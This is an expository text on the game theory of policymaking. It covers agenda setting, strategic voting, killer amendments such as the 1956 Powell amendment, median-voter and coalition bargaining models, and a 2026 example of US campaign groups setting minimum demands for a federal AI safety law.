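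Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, model this problem over two rounds. A proposer needs the consent of a *veto player*, someone who can block the proposal, and neither knows who will hold either position in the second round. A proposer who wants major reform may ask for less in the first round so that a future ally, still unhappy with the old policy, will accept a larger change in the second. A proposer who expects stalemate in the second round should get as much as possible in the first, because nobody will be able to undo it.

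Asking for less now in the hope of a friendlier veto player later makes sense only if the proposer is fairly sure of keeping the right to propose. Let e be the distance between the proposer's ideal point and the current veto player's, and m the distance between the proposer's ideal point and that of a future reform-minded veto player. When a reform-minded veto player becomes more likely and a hostile one less likely, the proposer asks for less now only if its chance of keeping the right to propose exceeds 1/2 + m/(2e), which is 70% if m is 40% of e. Otherwise it asks for more, because there is less risk that a hostile veto player will help an opponent reverse the reform.

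The five actors can show how such a reversal works. Suppose E has raised the rule from 20 to 60 under a simple majority. Then a new member whose ideal point is 25 replaces C, and A gains the right to propose. B and the new member both prefer 10 to 60, so A can propose 10 and win. If the rule had stayed at 20, both would have rejected any cut. E's earlier success therefore leads to a weaker rule than the original 20.

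Buisseret and Bernhardt give three historical examples of actors who seemed to reason in this way:

- In 1867, a Conservative British government extended the vote to many working-class men. One historian they cite argues that this concession postponed further reform for nearly 20 years.
- In 1969, left-wing Labour politicians who wanted to abolish the House of Lords helped defeat their own government's plan to weaken it. Michael Foot, who led them, feared that a reformed chamber would gain legitimacy and last longer. Parliament did not remove most hereditary peers until 1999.
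- In 2009, the American campaign group TheClean.org opposed a climate bill that would have created a market in emissions permits. The group feared that the public would think the problem was solved. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it never became law.

These cases show that politicians and campaigners think about the next fallback. Those who held out may still have misjudged the odds, and the 30-year wait for Lords reform suggests how long such a mistake can delay change.

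Other models allow many more rounds. If A and E took turns proposing and everyone thought only about the current vote, the five actors' standard would swing between 20 and 60 under majority rule, because C would accept each change. In *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs*, Baron (1996) studied legislators who look further ahead and whose preferences stay the same. Policy in his model may move either way in a given round, but it eventually settles at the median member's ideal point. If that applied here, E could reasonably expect a standard of 60 to be temporary and the long-run standard to be about 40.

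Preferences that change over time can produce a much worse result. Dziuda and Loeper found in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2010) that members with very similar preferences can then behave as if they disagreed sharply, and that negotiations between very patient members can stop altogether. A member may reject a change it wants today because reversing the change later would require the others' consent. For example, C might want a standard of 60 during an emergency but vote against it, knowing that D and E would resist a return to 40 afterwards. An expiry date would reduce C's worry, because the old rule would return unless the members renewed the new one.

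### A public minimum in the US Senate

In September 2026, American campaign groups faced a choice like E's over federal rules for advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) draws on Reuters reporting to describe a draft under negotiation in the Senate. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe. The draft would also override state AI laws, a step American lawyers call *preemption*.

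On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signatories. Others included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies. They set out three demands as the minimum for a federal law:

- The government, and not AI companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards.
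- Independent evaluators should test advanced models, and this should be mandatory.
- Federal law should set a floor that states can exceed. Congress should not remove strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

The third demand concerns the fallback. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois already had safety laws for the most advanced models, and that a related House bill would replace these laws with federal rules. To see what an override changes, suppose half of the activity E cares about takes place under a state rule of 50 and half under a rule of 20.

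| Outcome | Standard in strict states | Standard elsewhere | E's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 50 | 20 | 55 |
| Federal standard of 40 that overrides state law | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Federal standard of 30 that overrides state law | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Federal floor of 40 | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Federal floor of 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

E should accept any floor that raises the standard somewhere, because a floor leaves stricter state rules in place. An overriding standard makes E worse off only if it is below 35. On these figures, E should accept an override at 40, even though it weakens the rule in the strict states. Refusing outright to trade strong state laws for a weaker federal one can therefore be a mistake. But a developer may prefer to build one model that meets the strictest state's rule and sell it everywhere. In that case, the standard without an override is effectively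 50 across the country, and E should reject any override below 50.

An override can also prevent later tightening. In June 2026, state lawmakers made this argument against a three-year override in a House draft called the Great American AI Act. In another letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, they wrote that it would freeze many state laws at a time of rapid technological change. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said at a panel that three years "is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). By contrast, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) argued for a temporary override that would give companies a single, predictable standard while Congress worked on a lasting one.

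Some opponents of the House draft liked parts of it. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), signed by multiple organisations, praised the draft's support for federal standard-setting and its transparency rules for large developers, but said that Congress could pass these separately at any time. In E's calculation, this amounts to claiming that p is high and the wait is short. Congress has the power to do this, but that does not show that it would.

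The fallback was also less secure than in the Oregon model, where the setter could not change it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. If the challenges succeeded, supporters of those laws would have less to lose from a federal override, and its drafters could offer them less. But the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so opponents had reason to think they could block an override that offered little in return.

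An actor can get a better offer by publicly stating the minimum it will accept. Suppose B makes the proposals and needs four votes. B can propose its ideal point, 30, and C, D and E will accept because they prefer 30 to 20. Now E announces that it will reject anything below 38. If B believes this, it will propose 38, which is 8 from its ideal point, because 20 is 10 away. Under a simple majority, E's announcement would have no effect, because B could still pass 30 with C and D. But if D joined E in demanding 38, B would again have to propose 38. One reason for groups to state a minimum together is that the proposer then can't win over whichever of them asks for least.

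The same announcement can also backfire. If E demands 45, B will prefer to keep the present rule, and E will lose 70 when it could have accepted 30 and lost only 60. E's threat is also hard to believe, because E would do better to accept 30 if B proposed it anyway. Making the demand in public helps only if backing down would harm E, for example by making its members trust it less. But the risk of that harm could also stop E from accepting a good compromise later.

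Stating a minimum can also reveal too much. The setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model leaves the deciding voter with no gain because it knows what that voter will accept. If B had planned to offer 38 to be safe, and E then said it could accept 30, B would offer 30 and E would lose eight points of strictness. The signatories of the September letter tried to limit this risk by calling their demands a foundation and naming further measures that deserved attention, such as whistleblower protections.

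The signatories also left themselves room to compromise. They did not promise to oppose a bill that fell short of their minimum, and they did not say how to judge whether a federal standard is "weaker" than a state one. This made it easier for groups with different aims to sign, but made the threat less precise. The signatories have no votes in the Senate, so their minimum matters only if senators expect to lose something by ignoring it.

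By December, the House bill had moved towards the third demand. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, released an outline on 19 November that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. It is hard to credit the letter with this shift, because its signatories had written to the Senate, and in early November the Democrats, Trahan's party, had won majorities in both chambers, which gave them control of the agenda from January.

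## Sincere and strategic votes

When E made the only proposal, C could do no better than vote sincerely. But if there is a third option or a later vote, a member can sometimes get a better result by voting against the option it likes best.

### Three options and one vote each

Suppose a committee of 20 members chooses between a lax, a moderate and a strict standard under *plurality rule*, where each member has one vote and the option with the most votes wins. The lax standard is the current rule and stays in place if there is a tie. Eight members like the lax standard best, five the moderate one and seven the strict one. The lax and strict blocs both rank the moderate standard second.

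| How members vote | Lax | Moderate | Strict | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes sincerely | 8 | 5 | 7 | Lax |
| One strict member switches to moderate | 8 | 6 | 6 | Lax |
| Four strict members switch to moderate | 8 | 9 | 3 | Moderate |
| All seven strict members switch to moderate | 8 | 12 | 0 | Moderate |
| All five moderate members switch to strict | 8 | 0 | 12 | Strict |
| Both blocs switch at once | 8 | 7 | 5 | Lax |

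If everyone votes sincerely, the lax standard wins, although 12 of the 20 members prefer the moderate one. The strict bloc can prevent this if at least four of its seven members vote for the moderate standard instead.

The strict bloc's best choice also depends on the moderates. If they prefer the strict standard to the lax one, the two blocs are in the same position as the two regulators choosing between X and Y. Each bloc wants the other to give way, but if both do so at once, the lax standard wins.

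Nash equilibrium is little help in predicting the result. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Meir, Lev and Rosenschein, 2014) points out that with three or more voters, almost any pattern of votes is an equilibrium. Even if all 20 members voted for an option they all ranked last, nobody could change the result by switching alone.

Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, narrow the possibilities by assuming that voters act on both their preferences and how likely they think each pair of options is to be in contention for first place. A *voting equilibrium* arises when the votes produce a result that justifies those beliefs. If all 20 members expect a contest between lax and moderate, the strict members vote for moderate, which wins by 12 to 8, and strict gets no votes, as everyone expected. If they expect a contest between lax and strict, and the moderates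 prefer strict to lax, then strict wins by 12 to 8 and the expectations are again correct. Myerson and Weber prove that at least one such equilibrium always exists. They also distinguish campaigning that changes what voters want from campaigning that changes only their view of which options can win. A bloc may therefore be able to change the result without persuading anyone that its standard is better.

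In this committee, a straw poll of first choices would favour the wrong compromise. It would show 8 votes for lax, 7 for strict and 5 for moderate, so the moderates would seem to be wasting their votes. If they all switched to strict, it would win, although 13 of the 20 members prefer moderate to strict. The strict bloc would have no reason to switch to moderate unless it also knew the moderates' second choices. If two or more of the five moderates prefer lax to strict, strict can't beat lax even if the remaining moderates vote for it, so the strict bloc should vote for moderate.

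Meir and colleagues find Myerson and Weber's model attractive but object that it requires difficult reasoning about probabilities and does not explain how voters would find an equilibrium. Myerson and Weber's model also treats each voter's influence as vanishingly small, which poorly describes a committee of 20. In Meir and colleagues' model, voters look at a poll, consider any result close to it possible, and avoid votes that could not help them in any of those cases. In simulations that started from sincere votes, support soon gathered behind two options, and strategic voting generally produced better winners than sincere voting did. Real groups may coordinate less completely. Myatt (2007), in *Theory of Strategic Voting*, notes that predictions that all support will go to two options depend heavily on *common knowledge* about the electorate, meaning that everyone knows the situation, knows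 that the others know it, and so on.

Changing the ballot can make coordination less important. Under *approval voting*, members may vote for as many options as they like, so the strict bloc could vote for both strict and moderate. Together with the five moderates' votes, that would give moderate at least 12. Myerson and Weber also studied a game in which candidates choose their positions before the vote. With three candidates, plurality rule did little to restrict the winner's position, whereas approval voting led to a winner at the median.

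### Voting in two stages

Many committees instead vote on two options at a time. In the *amendment procedure*, the winner of each vote faces the next option until every option has been considered. Anglo-Saxon and Scandinavian legislatures use this procedure (Curello and Sinander, 2020, *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*). In *Theory of Voting* (1969), Robin Farquharson analysed how members should vote if they think ahead to later rounds.

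Suppose three blocs of equal size consider a bill that would create a moderate standard. They first vote on an amendment that would make the standard strict. They then choose between the winning version and no standard.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates | Strict | Moderate | No standard |
| Moderates | Moderate | No standard | Strict |
| Opponents | No standard | Moderate | Strict |

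If everyone votes sincerely, the moderates and opponents defeat the amendment, and then the advocates and moderates pass the bill. But the opponents can do better by voting for the amendment, even though they like a strict standard least. They and the advocates pass the amendment, which makes the bill strict. The moderates then join the opponents in rejecting the bill, and the opponents get their first choice.

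The advocates can stop this by voting against the amendment, even though it contains their favourite standard. They can see why they should by working backwards from the final vote, which the strict standard would lose and the moderate one would win. So the vote on the amendment is in effect a choice between no standard and the moderate standard, which the advocates prefer.

| Opponents' first vote | Advocates' first vote | Result on the amendment | Final result |
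|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere (against) | Sincere (for) | Fails, two blocs to one | Moderate standard |
| Strategic (for) | Sincere (for) | Passes, two blocs to one | No standard |
| Strategic (for) | Strategic (against) | Fails, two blocs to one | Moderate standard |
| Sincere (against) | Strategic (against) | Fails unanimously | Moderate standard |

The bill fails only if the opponents look ahead and the advocates do not. Political scientists call an amendment that turns a majority for a bill into a majority against it a *killer amendment*.

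In the final vote, nobody gains from voting insincerely, because only two options remain and no further vote follows. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can change when members are unsure which option is better and each has private evidence. In one of its examples, voters decide on a stricter health policy that is worth having only if a virus is dangerous. Each voter's evidence points to high risk with a probability of 90% if the virus is dangerous and 40% if it isn't.

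Suppose 11 people vote and ten of them follow their evidence. The last voter's choice matters only if the others split five to five. But if the virus were dangerous, about nine of the ten should have seen evidence of high risk, so an even split suggests that it isn't. If high and low risk seemed equally likely at the start, an even split makes the odds of low risk about 60 to 1, even if the last voter's own evidence points to high risk. That voter should therefore vote against the policy. This matters for safety committees, whose members often disagree about how large a danger is as well as how much to spend on reducing it.

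Strategic voting need not lead to worse decisions in such cases. Han and colleagues prove that if groups of voters can coordinate, every equilibrium in a large electorate almost certainly produces the decision that the required majority would favour if it knew the facts. They assume that voters cannot discuss their evidence once they have it, whereas standards committees usually discuss theirs at length.

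### The Powell amendment

The best-known possible killer amendment was proposed in the United States in 1956. The House of Representatives was considering a bill to give states federal money for schools. According to Time, the bill would have spent $1.6 billion on 300,000 classrooms over four years. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Democrat from New York, proposed denying the money to states that did not comply with the decisions of the Supreme Court, which had ruled against racial segregation in schools two years earlier in *Brown v. Board of Education*.

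The House held three recorded votes on the bill on 5 July. The first two counts below come from Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* and *84th Congress > House > Vote 123*, and the third comes from Finocchiaro and Jenkins's *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*.

| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Add the Powell amendment | 225 | 192 |
| Send the bill back and substitute the Eisenhower administration's programme | 158 | 262 |
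| Pass the amended bill | 194 | 224 |

At least 31 members voted for the amendment but not for the amended bill. The political scientist William Riker argued that the unamended bill would have passed and that the amendment defeated it by driving away southern Democrats. He considered two explanations for why opponents of federal aid voted for the amendment. They may have done so only to defeat the bill, like the opponents in the three-bloc example, or they may have sincerely preferred the amended bill to the original, while preferring no bill to either.

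With sincere preferences of that kind, majorities go round in a circle, or *cycle*:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern supporters of aid | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern supporters of aid | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Opponents of aid | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

If the groups are equal in size, a majority prefers the amended bill to the original, the original to no bill, and no bill to the amended bill. When everyone votes sincerely, whichever option enters last wins. The House votes last on whether to pass the bill at all, so no bill passes. Curello and Sinander study a chair who exploits the order of votes when a committee ranks several options. They show that the chair can do as well as possible without knowing the members' preferences, provided the members' choice between any two options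 does not depend on earlier votes.

Under either explanation, northern supporters of aid could have saved the bill by voting against the amendment. The amendment would have failed if 17 of the 225 who supported it had voted no.

*Farquharson and Fenno* (Denzau, Riker and Shepsle, 1985) offers a possible explanation for why some members apparently voted strategically while others who were equally able to do so did not. Legislators care about the result in the House, but voters at home reward or punish them for the positions they take. A northern member who voted against desegregation to save the school bill would have had to explain a complicated plan to constituents who saw only the vote.

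A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an advocate values saving the bill at V and loses K at home by voting against the amendment. Voting strategically is worthwhile only if pV is greater than K, where p is the chance that this one vote decides the result. Even if the bill is worth 20 times as much as the loss at home, p has to exceed 5%. Since 17 votes had to change, few members could expect their own to be decisive. The advocates also had a free-rider problem, like the two firms on the river, because each would have preferred that enough of the others cast the embarrassing vote.

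Some advocates may not have faced this conflict. A member who preferred no federal money to money for segregated schools had no reason to oppose the amendment, whatever happened to the bill. The recorded votes look the same in both cases.

Scholars also disagree about whether the original bill had a majority. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers, John Gilmour, and Gerry Mackie doubted Riker's assumption that most southern Democrats supported it. Later, Lawrence Evans and colleagues found counts made at the time by party *whips*, the officials who ask members how they intend to vote. In those counts, enough southern Democrats answered "yes" or "leaning yes" to the original bill that it should have passed easily.

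The whip counts are the best evidence on this point, since the House never held a final vote on the original bill. But a member can tell a whip "leaning yes" and still vote no. Contemporary journalism is less useful. The Harvard Crimson's *The Powell Amendment* said in March 1956 that a school bill had "seemed destined for quick enactment", but it was describing President Eisenhower's own proposal, and the House refused to substitute the administration's programme in July. Time said the amendment triggered the defeat, but also blamed conservative Republicans' opposition to any federal aid for schools. Riker's account therefore seems more likely than not, though it depends on how members would have voted on the original bill.

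### How often amendments kill bills

Finocchiaro and Jenkins looked for other killer amendments in the House's recorded votes from 1953 to 2004. The House defeated 134 measures in a final vote during that period, 26 of them after adopting an amendment by recorded vote. The researchers used members' voting records to place them on a two-dimensional map, then checked whether the amendment and the final vote divided members along different lines, as one would expect if the amendment had introduced a new issue. Eight of the 26 cases fit this pattern, including the Powell amendment. After reading contemporary accounts of the other seven, they concluded that there had been at most five likely killer amendments in more than 50 years.

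One of the new cases was a 1974 bill on sugar. The House added two amendments that favoured farm workers, then rejected the bill by 209 votes to 175 because some Republicans would not support it with them. Another was a 1983 spending bill that lost the support of some liberal Democrats after the House added restrictions on paying for abortions. The sponsor of those restrictions may have cared more about them than about defeating the bill.

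These numbers may still understate the influence of killer amendments. Party leaders can keep a bill off the floor if they expect someone to attach one, or offer the amendment's sponsor something to drop it. The House also held few recorded votes on amendments before reforms in the early 1970s. Finocchiaro and Jenkins did not look for the tactic in the three-bloc example, in which opponents vote for the version they like least, but they cite work by Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal that found little evidence it was common.

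The low number is also consistent with widespread strategic voting. If advocates usually see the danger and vote against the amendment, it fails and the bill survives. Jenkins and Munger (2003), in *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress*, ask why some killer amendments succeed when theory suggests they should always fail. They focus on the political limits on legislators' ability to vote strategically, and add two cases from the years after the American Civil War. Drawing on this work, Finocchiaro and Jenkins describe those limits as tightest when the amendment divides the majority party and concerns an issue that voters care about and can easily understand. An amendment about race or abortion fits this description much better than one about calibrating a measuring instrument. A safety committee is therefore more vulnerable when its members' supporters strongly want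 the proposed addition, such as a ban on a notorious chemical.

### Rules that leave nothing to gain from lying

In general, no reasonable voting rule can remove every incentive to vote strategically. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved this for rules that collect each voter's ranking and choose one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may have any ranking, then either one voter's favorite among those options always wins, or some voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. The theorem does not show how often voters can gain this way, so some rules may be much harder to exploit than others.

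The condition that voters may have any ranking is important. Suppose two members choose between lax, moderate and strict standards by each naming a favourite. The moderate standard applies unless both name strict or both name lax. Member 1 ranks strict first, lax second and moderate last, while Member 2 ranks lax first. If both are honest, the result is moderate, which Member 1 likes least. Member 1 does better by naming lax, which then wins because both members have named it.

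Lying helps Member 1 only because it ranks moderate, the middle option, last. If preferences are single-peaked, no member has that ranking. A member who likes strict best then prefers moderate to lax, and can't improve the result by naming another option. A member who likes moderate best can always get it by saying so.

Hervé Moulin's *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980) describes a family of such rules. The members report their ideal points, the rule adds some fixed points that no member chose, and the group adopts the median of the combined list. In the two-member example, the only fixed point is moderate. With five actors, the rule can add four fixed points. If two are at 0 and two at 100, they cancel out, and the result is the ordinary median of the reports, 40. If one is at 0, two are at the present rule of 20 and one is at 100, the list is 0, 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 70,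 90 and 100. The median is then 30, so the standard rises only as far as four of the five actors want. Under the four-vote rule, E could get 40 when only E could make a proposal, so collecting ideal points this way would remove part of an agenda setter's advantage.

Under the ordinary median rule, E has no reason to exaggerate, because a report of 100 leaves the median at 40. If E reports less than 40, the median falls, which is worse for E. C gets exactly what it wants. A and B want a lower result, but lying can only raise it.

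Averaging the reports may seem fairer because every report affects the result, but this also gives every actor a reason to exaggerate.

| What the actors report | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their true ideal points | 10 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 48 |
| E exaggerates | 10 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 50 |
| A, B, D and E exaggerate | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 48 |
| C responds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 40 |

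When A, B, D and E all exaggerate, their exaggerations offset each other and the average returns to 48. C wants 40, so it lowers its report to 0 and gets 40. The last row, in which all five reports are false, is a Nash equilibrium. A and B would like a lower standard but cannot report less than 0, and D and E would like a higher one but cannot report more than 100. An actor that reported honestly would do worse. If D reported 70 while the others kept to their equilibrium reports, the standard would fall to 34, even further from D's ideal point.

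The two rules give the same result here only because C's ideal point lies between 40 and 60. If it were 65, the median rule would give 65, but averaging would give 60 in equilibrium, with C, D and E all reporting 100. Even if the actors could be relied on to be honest, the better rule would depend on how they felt about large losses. Their losses add up to 120 at the median of 40 and 128 at the average of 48, so the median is better if losses are simply added. If each actor's loss grew with the square of the distance from its ideal point, the average would be better, with a total of 4,080 compared with 4,400.

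The median's advantage is harder to preserve when a standard covers several issues. The group can take the median on each issue separately if members' views on one do not depend on what the group decides about another. But a firm might accept a strict exposure limit only if inspections were light. Kim Border and James Jordan showed in 1983 that when preferences can interact this way, any rule that follows unanimous wishes and gives members no reason to misstate their preferences lets one member dictate the result.

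### How many people vote strategically

A ballot does not show how the voter ranks the options, so researchers have to infer it. Germany's parliamentary elections have offered one way to do this, because each voter has one vote for a local candidate and another for a party list. Voters have little reason to cast the list vote strategically unless a party is close to the 5% threshold for entering parliament. Researchers can therefore treat the list vote as a sign of the voter's preferred party and check whether the local vote goes to another party's candidate with a better chance of winning.

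Using this approach, researchers have put the share of strategic voters at about 30%, rising to about 45% in one contentious election year. The share fell to 9% where none of the local contenders came from a party allied with the voter's own. People seem much readier to abandon their favourite when an acceptable second choice can win. One weakness of the method is that some voters may support another party's local candidate because they like that person.

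Counting the voters who abandon a favourite also misses people who would do so if it helped. In the 20-member committee, a member of the lax bloc may be entirely strategic and still vote for lax, because lax can win. Using data from a Japanese general election, Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe estimated in *Inferring Strategic Voting* (2013) that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of these voted for a candidate other than their favourite. The first estimate is less certain than a direct count would be, because it depends on a model of what voters believed and wanted. But it shows why a low rate of switching is weak evidence that people vote sincerely. The same caution applies to Curello and Sinander's remark that non-strategic voting seems to be the norm in the US Congress.

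Experiments avoid the problem of unknown preferences by paying people according to which option wins. Robert Forsythe, Roger Myerson, Thomas Rietz and Robert Weber did this in *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (1993). They split a majority between two candidates, much like the moderate and strict blocs, and added a third candidate whom the majority disliked. Opinion polls before the vote made the disliked candidate less likely to win. This supports Myerson and Weber's view that shared expectations help voters coordinate.

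Karine Van der Straeten and colleagues compared several voting rules in *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (2010). They gave volunteers positions on a line and paid them more the closer the winner was to their position. The theory of strategic voting predicted individual votes very well under plurality and approval voting. It did poorly in two-round elections, where people relied on simple rules of thumb. When voters had to rank the candidates, they mostly voted sincerely. The volunteers seem to have voted strategically when they could easily work out how. Members of a standards committee have more time to work this out, and they often know one another's positions after years of drafting. But like the northern Democrats in 1956, they may have to justify their votes to the people they represent.

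## How a majority forms around a standard

Before members vote on a standard, someone has to gather enough support for it, and there are usually several ways to do so. Under majority rule, any three of the five actors can adopt a standard, which allows ten coalitions of three. Theories of coalition formation are meant to predict which coalition will form and what its members will agree on.

### Who joins

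William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that a winning coalition will be no larger than it needs to be. In his model the winners divide a fixed prize, so every unnecessary member takes a share from the others. He allowed that politicians who are unsure of their support may recruit a few extra members. His principle rules out coalitions of four or five among the five actors here, but it doesn't determine which of the ten possible coalitions of three will form.

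In *Conflict of Interest* (1970), Robert Axelrod expected coalition partners to be neighbours in their preferences, because neighbours have less to argue about. Only three of the ten coalitions consist of neighbours, and of these, A, B and C are the closest together.

| Coalition | Distance between its extremes | Standards all three accept if the present rule is 20 | Standards all three accept if each would otherwise keep its own rule |
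|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | Only 20 | 10 to 40 |
| B, C, D | 40 | 20 to 40 | 40 to 60 |
| C, D, E | 50 | 20 to 60 | 60 to 70 |

The last column assumes, as in the earlier example, that joining a common standard is worth 30 to each member before subtracting its distance from the standard. Axelrod's prediction works well here because the closest actors have the widest range of standards to choose from. But if all five already live under a rule of 20, A, B and C can't agree on any change, since A wants a lower standard and C a higher one. C, D and E are further apart, but they all want a higher standard. When the aim is to change an existing rule, similar preferences therefore matter less than a shared dislike of the fallback.

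Political scientists have mostly tested these theories on coalition governments. In a nine-country comparison, both made better predictions than a theory in which parties seek the coalition that gives them the most voting power. Yet many governments fit neither theory. Of 207 governments formed in twelve Western democracies between the Second World War and the early 1970s, 74 lacked a majority. Such governments survive because enough parties outside the cabinet tolerate them, so counting only the parties in the cabinet understates their support.

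In *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems*, Crombez (1994) presents a model that predicts how a government's size changes as its largest party becomes larger and more central. The government goes from a coalition with surplus members to a bare majority, and then to a minority government. A large central party is hard to replace because its opponents would have to unite parties on both sides of it. Crombez found support for the model's prediction in eleven parliamentary democracies.

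Coalitions behind safety standards have further reasons to exceed a bare majority. The decision rule may require it, as ISO's two-thirds test does. Supporters may also want spare votes in case some promises aren't kept. Suppose a standard needs three yes votes, each person who promised one has an independent 90% chance of delivering it, and everyone else votes no. The standard then passes 73% of the time with three promises, 95% with four and 99% with five.

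Extra members can also make a standard more valuable, whereas in Riker's model they only reduce each member's share of the prize. Suppose each member of a common standard of 50 gains 10 for every other member, perhaps from sales in the other member's market. An actor that stays outside keeps its own rule and gets 0.

| Actor | B, C and D join | B, C, D and E join | All five join |
|---|---|---|---|
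| A | 0 (outside) | 0 (outside) | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| E | 0 (outside) | −10 | 0 |

B, C and D gain from every new member, so they have no reason to stop at three. But A and E would each lose by joining without the other, so the coalition can grow to five only if each expects the other to join.

### Dividing a fixed prize

A standard often comes with something that members can divide, such as money for new equipment or a limited number of exemptions. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, provide the usual model of such bargaining. With five members and one unit to divide, it works as follows:

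1. Chance selects one member to propose a division. Each member has a one in five chance.
2. All five vote on the proposal. It passes if three of them support it, including the proposer.
3. If it fails, the process starts again with a new random draw. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the prize by δ, a number between 0 and 1. Very patient members have a δ close to 1.

If a vote fails, each member expects 1/5 of the unit on average, because all five are in identical positions before the next draw and will divide the whole unit. Waiting reduces the value of that share to δ/5, so a member will accept any offer of at least δ/5. The proposer needs two more votes, so it offers δ/5 to two members chosen at random, offers nothing to the other two and keeps 1 − 2δ/5.

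If members lose nothing by waiting, the proposer keeps 0.6, two partners get 0.2 each and the other two members get nothing. These shares are consistent with the expectation of 1/5, because a member proposes one time in five and is a partner two times in five, which gives an average of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.2. A partner who demanded 0.3 wouldn't get it, because the proposer would turn to one of the members it had left out.

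With n members and q votes needed, the proposer keeps 1 − (q − 1)δ/n. If the five patient members needed four votes, the proposer's share would fall to 0.4. Impatience helps the proposer, because partners who dislike waiting accept less. When δ is 0, the proposer keeps everything, just as Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter took the whole gain when C could expect no later proposal.

This solution, including its prediction of 0.6, assumes that members ignore the past when they propose and vote. Baron and Ferejohn showed that if members can respond to past behaviour, almost any division can be an equilibrium when there are enough of them and they are patient enough. For example, an equal division can last if everyone expects to vote down a greedy proposer and leave that member out of the next deal.

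### Choosing a policy

Members can't divide a level of strictness the way they divide money, because everyone gets the same level. In 2000, Jeffrey Banks and John Duggan adapted the bargaining model to this kind of choice. The main result of *Bargaining Foundations of the Median Voter Theorem* (Cho and Duggan, 2007) is that, when the options lie on a single line, the proposals that can pass converge on the median member's ideal point as members become more patient.

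The five actors can show why. When E could make one proposal, C accepted 60 because the alternative was to keep 20 permanently. Now suppose that if C refuses, the rule stays at 20 for one more round and chance then selects a new proposer, who may be C. Suppose also that losses grow with the square of the distance from an actor's ideal point. In that case a proposal passes exactly when C accepts it. Let a be the greatest distance from 40 that C will accept. Then:

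a² = (1 − δ) × 20² + δ × (the average squared distance from 40 of the next proposal)

Each actor, when selected, proposes the acceptable level closest to its own ideal point. Solving the equation gives these ranges:

| δ | Lowest standard that can pass | Highest standard that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 57 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 36 | 44 |

When δ is 0.99, C loses very little by waiting one more round, so E can't get more than 44. This result depends on C having some chance of a better proposal. If only E could ever propose, and E made the same offer every round, the equation would give a = 20 for every δ below 1, and E would get 60 however patient C was.

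Cho and Duggan strengthen the result by dropping the assumption that members ignore the past. Even if members reward and punish one another for earlier votes, patient members end up close to the median and lose little from any delay on the way, provided each member has at least some minimum chance of proposing in every round. When members divide a prize instead, patience allows almost any outcome. The results differ because C's ideal point beats every other level of strictness, whereas any division of a prize loses to some other division, because the two members who got nothing can always offer one of the partners more than 0.2 to desert the proposer.

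### What people do in experiments

In *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*, Baranski and Morton (2020) collected the data from experiments on Baron and Ferejohn's majority-rule game through 2018. They analysed the experiments in which members had equal bargaining power. In these, volunteers repeatedly divided real money in small groups. The table shows the average share that proposers asked for in the first round of their sixth to tenth games.

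| Members | δ | Could they talk first? | Predicted share for the proposer | Share requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | No | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | No | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.8 | No | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1 | No | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.5 | No | 0.78 | 0.26 |

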